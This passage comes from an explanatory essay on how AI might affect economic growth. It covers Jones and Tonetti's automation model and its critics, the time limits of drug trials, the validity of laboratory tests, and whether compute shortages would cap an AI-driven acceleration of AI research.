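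The results have also changed between drafts, and the March 2026 version describes its numbers as preliminary. The February abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), says capital productivity had grown at least 5 percentage points faster than labour and general productivity combined. The March version gives at least 3 points, measured against labour productivity alone. A February summary, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes around half of past economic growth to automation. That may be compatible with the 87 percent, since a loss of 1 percentage point is most of TFP growth but only about half of the 2 percent annual growth in American income per person.

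### Growth paths to 2060 and beyond

To make projections, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Output funds research, research produces ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks, which raises output again. They call this loop a flywheel. Research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so the same weak links slow both.

They run the model with two rates of machine improvement. If machines keep improving as they have in private business, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be with constant 2 percent growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income in that simulation becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require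 people. Infinite income means only that the model no longer applies, but even the growth before that point would be unprecedented in American history.

Charles Jones's slides from a talk in May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), show slightly higher numbers for the slow case and considerably higher ones for the fast case, where growth reaches 13 percent in 2040.

Each speed has three possible endings, in which machines eventually do every task, never do the last 3 percent or so, or approach full automation without reaching it. In the slow simulation, the three paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines can do everything, but if some tasks always need people, it falls toward the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5 percent a year.

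The strength of the flywheel depends on a number they call Φ, which combines the effect of output on ideas with the effect of ideas on output. In the intermediate case, growth of income per person eventually settles at

$$g = \frac{\Phi\,n}{1-\Phi}$$

where n is population growth. If Φ exceeds 1, growth never settles and keeps accelerating. Φ is 0.95 in the slow simulation and 2.06 in the fast one. With n at 1 percent a year, even the slow simulation eventually reaches growth of 19 percent, though only after a very long time. That number is fragile. If Φ were 0.9, the figure would be 9 percent, and if the population stopped growing, it would be zero. The simulations say more about the next few decades than about the long run, and for those decades the main question is how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks.

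### Objections to the slow forecast

Bayesian Investor expects that to happen much sooner. It predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, because it expects general-purpose robots to match a typical human worker around the end of this decade. Jones and Tonetti think people will keep doing some tasks, such as calming a patient with dementia at night or rewiring an old building, for at least several more decades. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at any of those tasks that growth requires.

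Much of this disagreement is about how soon automation will arrive, and the model is compatible with either answer. In the fast simulation, quicker automation transforms the result even though σ stays at 0.3. But the evidence for a date as early as 2030 is weak. Bayesian Investor relies on a chart from the research organisation METR, which shows AI completing ever longer tasks, and argues that the pattern will extend to physical work. METR's tasks are mostly software work, and progress on them does not establish how soon robots will be able to do physical jobs such as rewiring a house.

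Bayesian Investor also blames the slow growth almost entirely on the low σ, which the blog gives as 0.2 in the draft it discusses, but the calculations don't support this. An approximation in the March version puts Φ for private business at about 0.9 when σ is 0.2, 1.0 when it is 0.3, and 1.3 when it is 0.5. Raising the share of remaining tasks automated each year from 1.7 percent to the 4 percent used in the computer simulation roughly doubles Φ.

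The choice of 0.3 is defensible. Estimates of σ between capital and labour mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that σ between tasks must be lower, because firms can also respond to prices by automating. But like the estimates for research teams, these estimates come from ordinary variation, so they are weak evidence about an input that has become almost free.

Bayesian Investor adds that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. This is true within the model, where capital can in principle do everything and firms can always build more of it. Outside the model, robots need energy and land, and Bayesian Investor expects energy to be one of the limits on growth after 2030. It would then matter how well machines substitute for energy, just as it now matters how well they substitute for people.

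Coey criticizes how the model represents innovation. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task, so researchers cannot focus on the tasks that hold everything else back. Real companies would have a strong incentive to focus on those tasks. But they had the same incentive in the past, and the measured rate of automation has stayed near 2 percent a year since 1950, slowing slightly after 2000. These figures already include the results of directed research, so the criticism holds only if AI makes such research more effective than it has been.

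Coey also doubts that AI would leave the process of discovery unchanged. If AI makes it easier to build on earlier work, the exponent φ, which Jones and Tonetti set at −2, should rise. With φ at −1 and everything else the same, Φ in the slow simulation rises from 0.95 to about 1.4, so growth eventually explodes. But the explosion is more than a century away according to Jones and Tonetti's rough formula for the timing, because growth starts at 2 percent. The same formula gives too early a date for the fast simulation. A permanent improvement in how research works could therefore change long-run growth completely without changing the next few decades much. Coey also points out that the model cannot represent AI improving itself faster than it improves everything else. This objection is harder to answer, because the model has no separate stock of ideas about AI.

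Another suggestion is to add digital workers as a separate input whose number grows with investment. They would enter the equations the same way capital does, so they would change the result only if they improved or multiplied faster than other machines. The fast simulation is already a crude version of this.

Coey's point about people and machines working on a task together is more damaging. Jones and Tonetti assume that computers do not make people better at the tasks people still do. If AI helps a nurse or an electrician work faster, human productivity could grow by more than the 0.5 percent a year that Jones and Tonetti chose largely by introspection. That rate sets long-run growth if some tasks never pass to machines, so raising it to 2 percent would raise long-run growth to 2 percent. Their historical estimate of z + h suggests that tools have not helped people much in the past, but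 that estimate rises to 1.1 percent if ChatGPT overstated the rate of automation by a factor of two.

Both critics object to extrapolating from the past. The industry data end as early as 2017, and even the series for private business ends in 2023. A longer record supports Jones and Tonetti, since American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, the combustion engine and the computer. Charles Jones suggests that such inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI may do the same. The record is good evidence that another powerful technology need not raise the growth rate. It is weaker evidence about a technology that can learn most kinds of work, because none of the earlier ones could.

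Experts would probably still disagree about AI's economic effects even if they agreed more about how fast AI will advance. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, find that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about when it will arrive.

### Who earns the income

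When inputs are complements, income moves toward the owners of whatever is scarce. In the harmonic-mean economy with equal weights, the share of income paid to intelligence falls from half to about 1 percent when intelligence becomes 100 times as abundant, and the rest goes to the physical input.

Computers have followed this pattern in a mild form. Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. These figures mostly predate the large investments in AI data centres, which may push the share up again while chips are in short supply.

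How workers fare depends a great deal on whether machines take over part of their job or all of it. Charles Jones gives the example of radiologists, whose numbers and pay have risen since the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that medical schools should stop training them. Reading scans is only part of their work, and automating even three quarters of a job's tasks can raise pay by making the remaining quarter more valuable. Jones expects Uber drivers to do worse, because a self-driving car does the whole job.

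Talent could be the scarce input. Digital technology can copy many kinds of labour and capital very cheaply. *Digital Abundance and Scarce Genius* (2019), by Seth Benzell and Erik Brynjolfsson, adds a third factor, "genius", that the technology cannot copy and whose supply is fixed. If genius is a strong enough complement to the other two, innovations that make labour or capital more productive can lower both wages and interest rates, while the gains go to the owners of genius. Benzell and Brynjolfsson use this to explain why median wages and interest rates stagnated or fell for decades while digital technology advanced and growth did not speed up. They discuss superstar workers as one possible form of genius.

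Their theory accounts for several trends, but each has other possible causes, and nobody can measure genius directly. The theory also depends on exceptional ability remaining hard to copy. The powerful AI Amodei describes would make that ability abundant, and the high incomes would then go to the owners of something else.

Land and natural resources may stay scarce. Conversable Economist notes that AI will not create more of them, so their owners could gain even if they contributed nothing to the technology. Machines may also be scarce for as long as demand for them exceeds the capacity to build them. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, capital eventually receives all income if machines can do every task, and almost none if people remain essential for the last few percent of tasks. Charles Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth speeds up substantially only after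 the vast majority of weak links have gone. Before then, the people who do the remaining tasks could become very well paid, provided that displaced workers cannot easily learn to do those tasks.

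## Physical experiments and the time they take

Experiments provide information that reasoning from existing data cannot. A chemist can calculate roughly how tightly a molecule will bind to a protein, but nobody can calculate whether blocking that protein will help a patient with lung disease live longer. To find out, researchers have to give the drug to patients and wait for the results.

Experiments face four limits. Serial time is the time steps take when each has to wait for the one before. If a trial must observe every patient for a year, it lasts at least a year whatever its budget. Throughput is the number of experiments a laboratory or an industry can run in a given period, and it depends on equipment, staff and, in medicine, willing patients. Cost is the money each experiment uses. Predictive validity is how closely a test's result matches the outcome it stands in for, as when researchers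 use tumours in mice to predict what a drug will do to tumours in people.

Relieving one of these limits can leave the others in place. Robots can test a million compounds on cells in a dish, but if those cells react differently from a patient's lungs, the extra tests are of little use. Much of the time medical research takes depends on how quickly cells and patients respond, whereas experiments on AI models are limited mainly by computing power.

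### Amdahl's law and the calendar

Amdahl's law applies very directly to calendar time. If a share f of a project's duration cannot be shortened and everything else becomes k times as fast, then

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{f + (1-f)/k}$$

Suppose a project takes ten years, and six of those years cannot be shortened. Doubling the speed of the work in the other four years makes the whole project 1.25 times as fast, and a tenfold gain makes it 1.56 times as fast. Even if that work took no time, the project would still take six years, so the greatest possible speed-up is 10/6, or about 1.67.

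Jones's formula for a laboratory's budget gives a higher cap. If 60 percent of spending went on steps that did not improve, progress could still become up to 2.8 times as fast at θ = −1, because the laboratory would spend its savings on more of those steps. It could not use saved time in the same way, because finishing the chemistry early does not shorten a year of follow-up.

Amdahl's law limits how soon one project can finish, but many projects can run at the same time. If an industry starts ten times as many six-year projects each year, then after six years it will finish ten times as many each year, provided it has the money, staff and patients. Projects that build on one another's results gain much less, because each has to wait for the one before it.

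### From target to approval

Drug developers usually start with a target, typically a protein that contributes to a disease. They look for a compound that acts on it, and modify the compound until they have a preclinical candidate that seems potent and safe enough. After safety studies in animals, they test the drug in people in three phases and then apply for approval to a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) cites an estimate that the whole process can cost $2.6 billion and take up to 15 years.

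The trial figures below come from the FDA, via AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The figure for early discovery comes from Insilico Medicine (2026), a company that designs drugs with AI.

| Step | Usual duration | Share that moves on | What AI can shorten | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target to preclinical candidate | 2.5 to 4 years | – | Choice of target, design of compounds | Chemical synthesis, tests on cells and animals |
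| Phase 1: safety and dose, 20 to 100 people | Several months | About 70% | Planning and analysis | Observation of each dose |
| Phase 2: first signs of benefit, up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | About 33% | Planning, search for eligible patients | Recruitment and follow-up |
| Phase 3: proof of benefit, 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% | Planning, search for eligible patients | Recruitment and longer follow-up |
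| FDA review | About 6 to 10 months after the FDA accepts the application | – | Preparing documents and answers | The regulator's decision |

Together, the three pass rates imply that 6 or 7 percent of drugs entering trials get through all three phases. According to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, regulators approve about 12 percent of candidates, a rate that has changed little in decades. The FDA's Phase 3 figure may be too low, since an overall rate of 12 percent would require about half of Phase 3 drugs to succeed. At either overall rate, a company needs many attempts for each approval, and failures account for most of the cost of a successful drug.

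AI helps most before human trials begin. Insilico Medicine reports that it reaches a preclinical candidate in 12 to 18 months on average, after making and testing only 60 to 200 molecules per programme. That is about two years faster than usual, which would speed up a ten-year project by a factor of 1.25. The company has an incentive to present a flattering comparison, but *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the peer-reviewed paper on its leading drug, also gives roughly 18 months.

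That drug, rentosertib, shows how much of the remaining time depends on patients. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs. Its Phase 2a trial enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China, about three per site. Phase 3 will enrol 320 patients and treat each of them for 52 weeks. Even if every patient joined on the same day, the trial would last a year. AI might find eligible patients faster by searching hospital records, but it cannot shorten the 52 weeks unless researchers find an early measurement that reliably predicts the later result.

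Some of the delay has nothing to do with biology. Thirteen months passed between the publication of the Phase 2a results in June 2025 and the start of Phase 3 in July 2026, more than four times as long as patients took the drug in Phase 2a. Raising money, manufacturing the drug and agreeing on a trial design probably took much of that time. Part of the clinical period could therefore be shortened.

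### AI-designed drugs in trials

As of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI, the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill for which the Japanese company Takeda paid $4 billion. Takeda expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027. Its application is based on results from nearly 3,000 patients. In the two main Phase 3 trials, about 70 percent of those who took the drug had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* reports that more than 35 percent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, over 2.5 times the rate for Sotyktu, a rival pill already on the market.

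These are strong results, but AI deserves only part of the credit. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered the drug, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and the industry has no agreed standard for calling a drug "AI-discovered". Sotyktu acts on the same protein, TYK2, so Takeda began Phase 3 with good evidence from patients that blocking TYK2 relieves psoriasis. The success is stronger evidence of how well computers can help improve a molecule than of how well they can choose a target.

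Rentosertib is a better test of the second ability, because Insilico Medicine used AI both to pick the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. After a safety trial in 78 healthy people, the company gave the 71 patients the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. At the highest once-daily dose, the amount of air patients could breathe out after a full breath rose by an average of 98 millilitres, compared with a fall of 20 millilitres in the placebo group. But each of the four groups had only about 18 patients, and the trial was mainly meant to check safety, so chance could explain part of the difference. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium among the drug's rare side effects. Treating 320 patients for a year should show much more clearly whether the drug works.

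Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal nerve disease, but the drug did not progress beyond an early trial.

The overall figures are encouraging but based on limited data. Bilodeau reports that AI-designed drugs succeed more often than others in Phase 1, though that advantage may not last in later trials. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports that 45 percent of drugs from biotechnology companies built around AI advance from Phase 2, compared with 29 percent for the whole industry. If that gap were real and nothing else changed, the same number of trial starts would produce about 55 percent more approvals. However, advancing a drug is partly a business decision, and a young company with a single promising drug has strong reasons to continue.

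*AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) concludes that AI has sped up early discovery but has not yet solved the problem of clinical success. The latest evidence largely supports this conclusion, although zasocitinib has since produced better results than any Singh could cite from 2025.

### Why AlphaFold did not speed up the whole process

AlphaFold predicts protein shapes, which can help chemists design a compound that fits a target protein. Finding a shape in the laboratory could take months or years. If it took six months of a ten-year project, removing that step would make the project about 5% faster. Many projects would save less because their target's shape was already available.

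Protein structures had become much easier to obtain long before AlphaFold. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, report that determining one by X-ray crystallography took at least a thousand times fewer working hours than 50 years earlier, and that databases held 300 times as many structures as 25 years earlier. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. This suggests that drug development was seldom limited by a lack of structures, though costs might have risen even faster without them.

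A protein's structure also leaves many questions unanswered. Jones points out that cells modify proteins after making them, for instance by attaching phosphate groups, and that these changes affect what a protein does in a cancer. Some proteins move between several shapes, so predicting a single shape is less useful. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* treats rentosertib as a success for AI-assisted chemistry on a well-characterized target with one dominant shape, but that success still depended on laboratory tests. Even a perfect structure would not show whether blocking the protein helps the patient.

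AlphaFold's full effect may also take longer to appear. Its main paper came out in 2021, so a ten-year drug project that started from an AlphaFold prediction that year would end in 2031. The lack of a surge in drug approvals by 2026 is therefore weak evidence about whether AlphaFold leads to better drugs, but it is better evidence that a large advance in one step of drug development does not quickly shorten the others.

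### Skilled hands and automated laboratories

Physical experiments also require skill that written instructions convey badly. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how far AI could make up for a lack of this skill. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through a series of biology tasks. Half could use the internet and leading AI models from mid-2025, and the rest could use only the internet.

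Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With only nine completions, the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. But the AI group made more partial progress and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues monitored. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that seeing how to do something mattered more to them than having it explained.

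AI made a clearer difference on computer-based work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent. The two studies used different tasks and participants, so the gap between their results does not measure the value of manual skill. Newer models may also be better at guiding someone through a procedure. Professional laboratories already have trained technicians, so an experiment on beginners is only a rough guide to what AI can add there.

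Robots can do some of this manual work. Insilico Medicine attributes its short discovery times to AI and automation together, and it has used an automated laboratory to study TNIK inhibitors in ageing cells. Its figures do not separate the effects of AI and automation. They show that its programmes were faster and needed relatively few molecules, but not how much more work a robot did per day than a technician would have.

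The effects of laboratory automation have been measured more clearly over its longer history. Scannell and Bosley report that high-throughput screening, in which machines test large libraries of compounds against a protein, cut the cost of such tests tenfold from the mid-1990s. During the 1980s and 1990s, new methods of synthesis let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year. Automated laboratories controlled by AI could increase throughput and cut costs further.

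Robots do less to shorten each experiment than to increase the number a laboratory can run at once. Suppose one round of an experiment takes two weeks, including one week for cells to grow. Robots that work all night might eliminate the other week, making each round twice as fast. The laboratory could run a thousand rounds in parallel, but it would still have to wait for the cells to grow before it could learn from the results.

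### Testing more and testing better

Scannell and Bosley asked why drugs became much more expensive while many research tools improved. Their model gives each candidate drug a score on a laboratory test and a true value in patients. The correlation between the two, ρ, measures the test's predictive validity. If ρ is 1, the test ranks drugs perfectly, and if it is 0, the test gives no information about their value in patients. A company with high throughput can test many candidates and keep only those with the best scores.

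A simplified version shows why validity matters so much. Suppose a company tests N candidates and picks the highest scorer, and both scores and true values follow a bell curve. The expected quality of its choice is ρ times the expected highest score. That highest score rises very slowly with N, from 3.85 standard deviations for 10,000 candidates to 4.86 for a million. The table gives the expected quality of the chosen drug, in standard deviations above the average candidate.

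| Correlation with results in patients (ρ) | 10,000 candidates | 100,000 candidates | 1,000,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.16 | 1.32 | 1.46 |
| 0.4 | 1.54 | 1.75 | 1.95 |
| 0.5 | 1.93 | 2.19 | 2.43 |
| 0.6 | 2.31 | 2.63 | 2.92 |

Raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.4 is worth more than testing a hundred times as many candidates. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 is worth more than a tenfold increase, though less than a hundredfold one. In Scannell and Bosley's full model, where only a small fraction of candidates would ever work in patients, a change of 0.1 in the correlation also matters more than a tenfold change in throughput over much of the range they examine.

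Adding more tests is often a poor substitute for a good one. In one simulation, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 with results in patients finds one successful drug per 14 candidates, while a series of three tests with correlations of 0.6 finds one per 70. A second test can even lower the success rate if it agrees closely with the first but poorly with results in patients. AI predictions carry this risk when developers train a model only on data from cells or animals, because the model may reproduce the errors in those data.

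Many current tests probably have low validity. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites estimates that 75 to 90 percent of preclinical results from high-profile journals fail to replicate in independent experiments. For stroke, it reports that there is no evidence that preclinical results carry over to patients, despite massive investment.

Scannell and Bosley go further and suggest that the average validity of laboratory models of disease has fallen. A good model tends to produce good treatments, after which companies have less reason to work on that disease and move on to diseases with worse models. This is plausible but remains a hypothesis, because nobody has tracked the validity of these models over 60 years. Competition from older drugs also makes it harder for new ones to succeed commercially, whatever the quality of the tests.

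Measuring a laboratory test's validity is itself slow. To distinguish a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.6 with reasonable confidence, a company would need more than 200 drugs that had been through both the test and a clinical trial. An improvement worth as much as a tenfold increase in throughput could therefore go unnoticed for years.

Some AI companies are trying to predict the results of clinical trials. KSL describes simulated trials that take a month or less, and reports that the start-up BioinvestGPT correctly forecast five of six real trials. The company shared its analyses with Reuters before the results came out, so it did not select its successes afterwards. But six trials are very few, and coin tosses would get at least five right about 11 percent of the time. Reliable simulations would be very valuable, because the drug industry spends about $140 billion a year on human testing.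 KSL also cites a McKinsey report that investment in AI for drug discovery still goes mainly to designing molecules, where the technology works best, and less to proving that drugs work.

### Amodei's case for a compressed century

Amodei expects powerful AI to deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He imagines a virtual biologist that chooses experiments and invents methods as well as analysing data. Better choices would yield more information from the same number of experiments, and new instruments could produce kinds of data that do not exist today.

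He bases much of his argument on the history of such tools. He estimates that about one major discovery a year accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. Many of these discoveries are ways of measuring living systems or changing them precisely, such as new microscopes, genome sequencing and the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. The same few people make many of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known of the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it for general gene editing. Because most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, researchers could pursue them at the same time.

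This is a serious argument, but it draws mainly on successes. Researchers who make several major discoveries often have better equipment and colleagues too, and an idea can look obvious once someone has shown it works. A new tool also takes years to benefit patients. Scientists demonstrated CRISPR as a programmable editing tool in 2012, and regulators first approved a treatment based on it in late 2023.

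Amodei doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into one year, because experiments take a minimum amount of time. But he thinks a great deal of work could proceed in parallel, and he is open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years. This is consistent with Amdahl's law, which does not limit how many projects can run at once.

His case is harder to make for clinical trials. He argues that they are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so only a huge study can detect the benefit. He is partly right, because a drug with twice the effect needs only about a quarter as many patients to demonstrate it. He also points to the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which were approved in nine months. But those trials could measure protection quickly because infections were so common, which would not be possible for a disease that develops over decades.

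Companies also need to look for rare harms, even when a drug's benefits are large. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, a company can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If none of 300 patients has it, the company can be equally confident only that the rate is below about 1 in 100. Zasocitinib's effect on the skin is large enough to detect in a fairly small trial, yet Takeda submitted data from nearly 3,000 people and followed some of them for a year.

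Amodei's timetable assumes that developing a drug could take about a year from start to finish and that researchers would need only a few tries. Three tries in a row would then take three years, or 18 if each took six years, as in the example of the ten-year project. His forecast for medicine therefore depends on much faster trials as well as faster discovery, though basic biology could still advance quickly without faster trials.

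Running ten times as much human testing at once would cost about $1.4 trillion a year at present prices. Better prediction would be a cheaper way to get more new drugs. If companies could identify in advance the 12 percent of candidates that will win approval, and find enough equally good ones to fill the remaining trials, the present number of trial starts would yield about eight times as many new drugs.

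Amodei's view is closer to Scannell and Bosley's than it first appears. Scannell and Bosley suspect that creating valid disease models is the main constraint on drug research, and Amodei hopes that AI will produce more accurate cell models, animal models and simulations. It is uncertain how much of that accuracy AI can gain from existing data. Where it needs new results from patients, improving the models will take as long as the trials that supply those results.

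## Computing power as a limit on AI research

AI researchers test a new training method by training a model with it and measuring the result. For a small model, this may take only hours if they have enough computing power, or compute, whereas many experiments in biology and medicine have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover. Most of the remaining work is programming and analysis. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them.

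In a software-only acceleration, AI would find better algorithms, the algorithms would improve the AI, and progress would keep speeding up without additional chips. Much of the dispute over whether this can happen is about the compute that experiments need.

### Two uses of computing power

A laboratory that uses AIs as researchers needs compute to run them (inference) and additional compute for the experiments they design. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company automating its research would use 5 to 10 percent of its compute to run the AIs and 35 percent for their experiments.

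The supply of intelligence depends partly on the compute that runs the AI. If each copy of the AI needs 100 chips, a laboratory with a million chips can run 10,000 copies, and an algorithm that halves the requirement lets it run 20,000 on the same chips. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people such companies now employ.

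More efficient training does not reduce the compute needed for experiments at the scale of the largest models in the same way. Laboratories use the gain to train more capable models, so a test at a tenth of the largest scale still takes a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. More intelligence therefore does not automatically bring more of these experiments, which makes the compute they need a separate complement to intelligence.

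*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only the compute that runs AI researchers, with the number of chips held fixed. Even if that model allows an acceleration, a shortage of experiments could prevent one, so the two uses of compute need separate treatment.

### When software progress runs away

Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale made the first attempt to measure how well research labour and compute replace each other in AI laboratories. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, start from an equation for the improvement of algorithms:

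$$\dot A = \zeta A^{\varphi}\,F(K, L)^{\lambda}, \qquad L = H + \frac{A\,K_{\text{run}}}{c}$$

A is the quality of the algorithms and K is the compute for experiments. Research labour L consists of human researchers (H) and copies of an AI that can fully replace them. The number of copies depends on A, the compute set aside for running them (K_run), and the compute each one needs at the start (c). F is the two-input CES function with elasticity of substitution σ. The exponent φ is below 1 if each further percentage gain is harder to find, and λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.

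If the number of chips is fixed, the condition for explosive growth depends on σ. In the table, a is the weight of compute in F, and the example uses φ = 0.5, λ = 0.75 and a = 0.5.

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive growth | Left side in the example |
|---|---|---|
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.5 (no) |
| σ = 1 | φ + (1 − a)λ > 1 | 0.875 (no) |
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.25 (yes) |

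If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Growth can explode only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. But then human researchers alone would eventually produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, extra AI researchers can make up for the lack of compute, and effort keeps rising with the quality of the algorithms. At σ = 1 it also keeps rising, but more slowly.

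The last condition means that λ/(1 − φ) must exceed 1. Researchers call this ratio the return to research, r. Davidson describes it as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. The example's value of 1.5 is reasonable because Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and there were no other bottlenecks, full automation would make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Whether compute would be a bottleneck depends on σ.

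### Two estimates from the same laboratories

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 firm-years of spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a firm minimizes its costs, σ is the percentage by which it increases compute per employee when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute. They took wages from company accounts and job advertisements, staff numbers from a business database, and compute prices from the rental rates of AI chips.

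For raw compute, they found a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes. When they instead counted near-frontier experiments, meaning those close in size to the laboratory's largest training runs, σ was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make experiments and researchers perfect complements. The first result allows for a software-only acceleration, while the second practically rules it out.

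The two estimates differ because compute became much cheaper while the largest experiments became more expensive. Suppose that over several years the price of compute falls to a quarter relative to wages, and a laboratory increases its research compute per employee 16-fold. Use has quadrupled with each halving of the price, so σ is 2. If the compute needed for the largest training run also grew 32-fold, a full-size experiment costs 8 times as much relative to wages, and the laboratory can run half as many per employee as before. The price has doubled three times while use has halved once, so σ is one third.

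The raw-compute estimate has better data behind it, but it falls to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu use only the years from 2020, and to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, although 0.89 is below the dividing line of σ = 1. With equal weights, σ = 0.89 would still allow research to become about 300 times as fast, so the practical difference from σ = 1 might not appear for a long time.

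The estimate for near-frontier experiments has a more basic weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no separate data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. Under this assumption, each laboratory could run the same number of full-size experiments every year. Because the regression also controls for training compute, only staff numbers can vary. The estimate of −0.10 therefore means that, for a given size of training run, staff numbers hardly changed with the relative price of compute. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio of research to training compute changed over time.

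### How much compute goes on research

The one-third figure comes from press reports about OpenAI in 2024. The research organisation Epoch AI reached a very different result from similar reports, which put training compute at $3 billion and research compute at $1 billion, with the research cost spread over several years in the accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which gives $2 billion of actual research spending and a total of $5 billion. It estimated that the final training runs behind the models OpenAI released cost only about a tenth of that total.

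The other 90 percent, which people often describe as spending on experiments, also includes synthetic data, basic research and models that companies never release, according to Denain and Wu (2026) in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies, where final runs took 22.6 percent of spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. Final runs probably account for a larger share of actual calculations than of spending, because chips stand idle more often during experiments.

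On these figures, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development as on final training runs, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed it spent a third as much. An error of that size would not affect either estimate of σ if it were the same every year, because the regressions use only changes within each firm. But the estimates could be wrong if the ratio of other research and development spending to spending on final training runs changed over time. To raise the second estimate from −0.10 to 1, that ratio would need to have risen by 1.1 percent for each 1 percent rise in wages relative to compute prices, with the size of training runs unchanged.

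The ratio of research compute to final training compute has certainly changed since the period Whitfill and Wu studied. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, although the final training run for GPT-5 was smaller than the one for GPT-4.5. Nobody has published a comparable series for earlier years. Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is best read as showing how much the result depends on how an experiment is defined.

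### Davidson's case against a low ceiling

Tom Davidson accepts that compute could become a bottleneck but doubts that it would happen early. His research note for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), starts with Epoch AI's objection. In American manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital is about 0.7. If the same value applied to AI research, and labour and compute had equal weight, unlimited AI labour could make progress only about 6 times as fast.

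He considers a ceiling below 10 implausible because a vast number of excellent researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the software. He mentions a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee. The median answer was six times. Manufacturing data measure the effect of more workers rather than better ones. He also expects laboratories to reorganise their research around whichever inputs are cheap, as he thinks economies do over longer periods. His preferred range for θ is −0.2 to 0.

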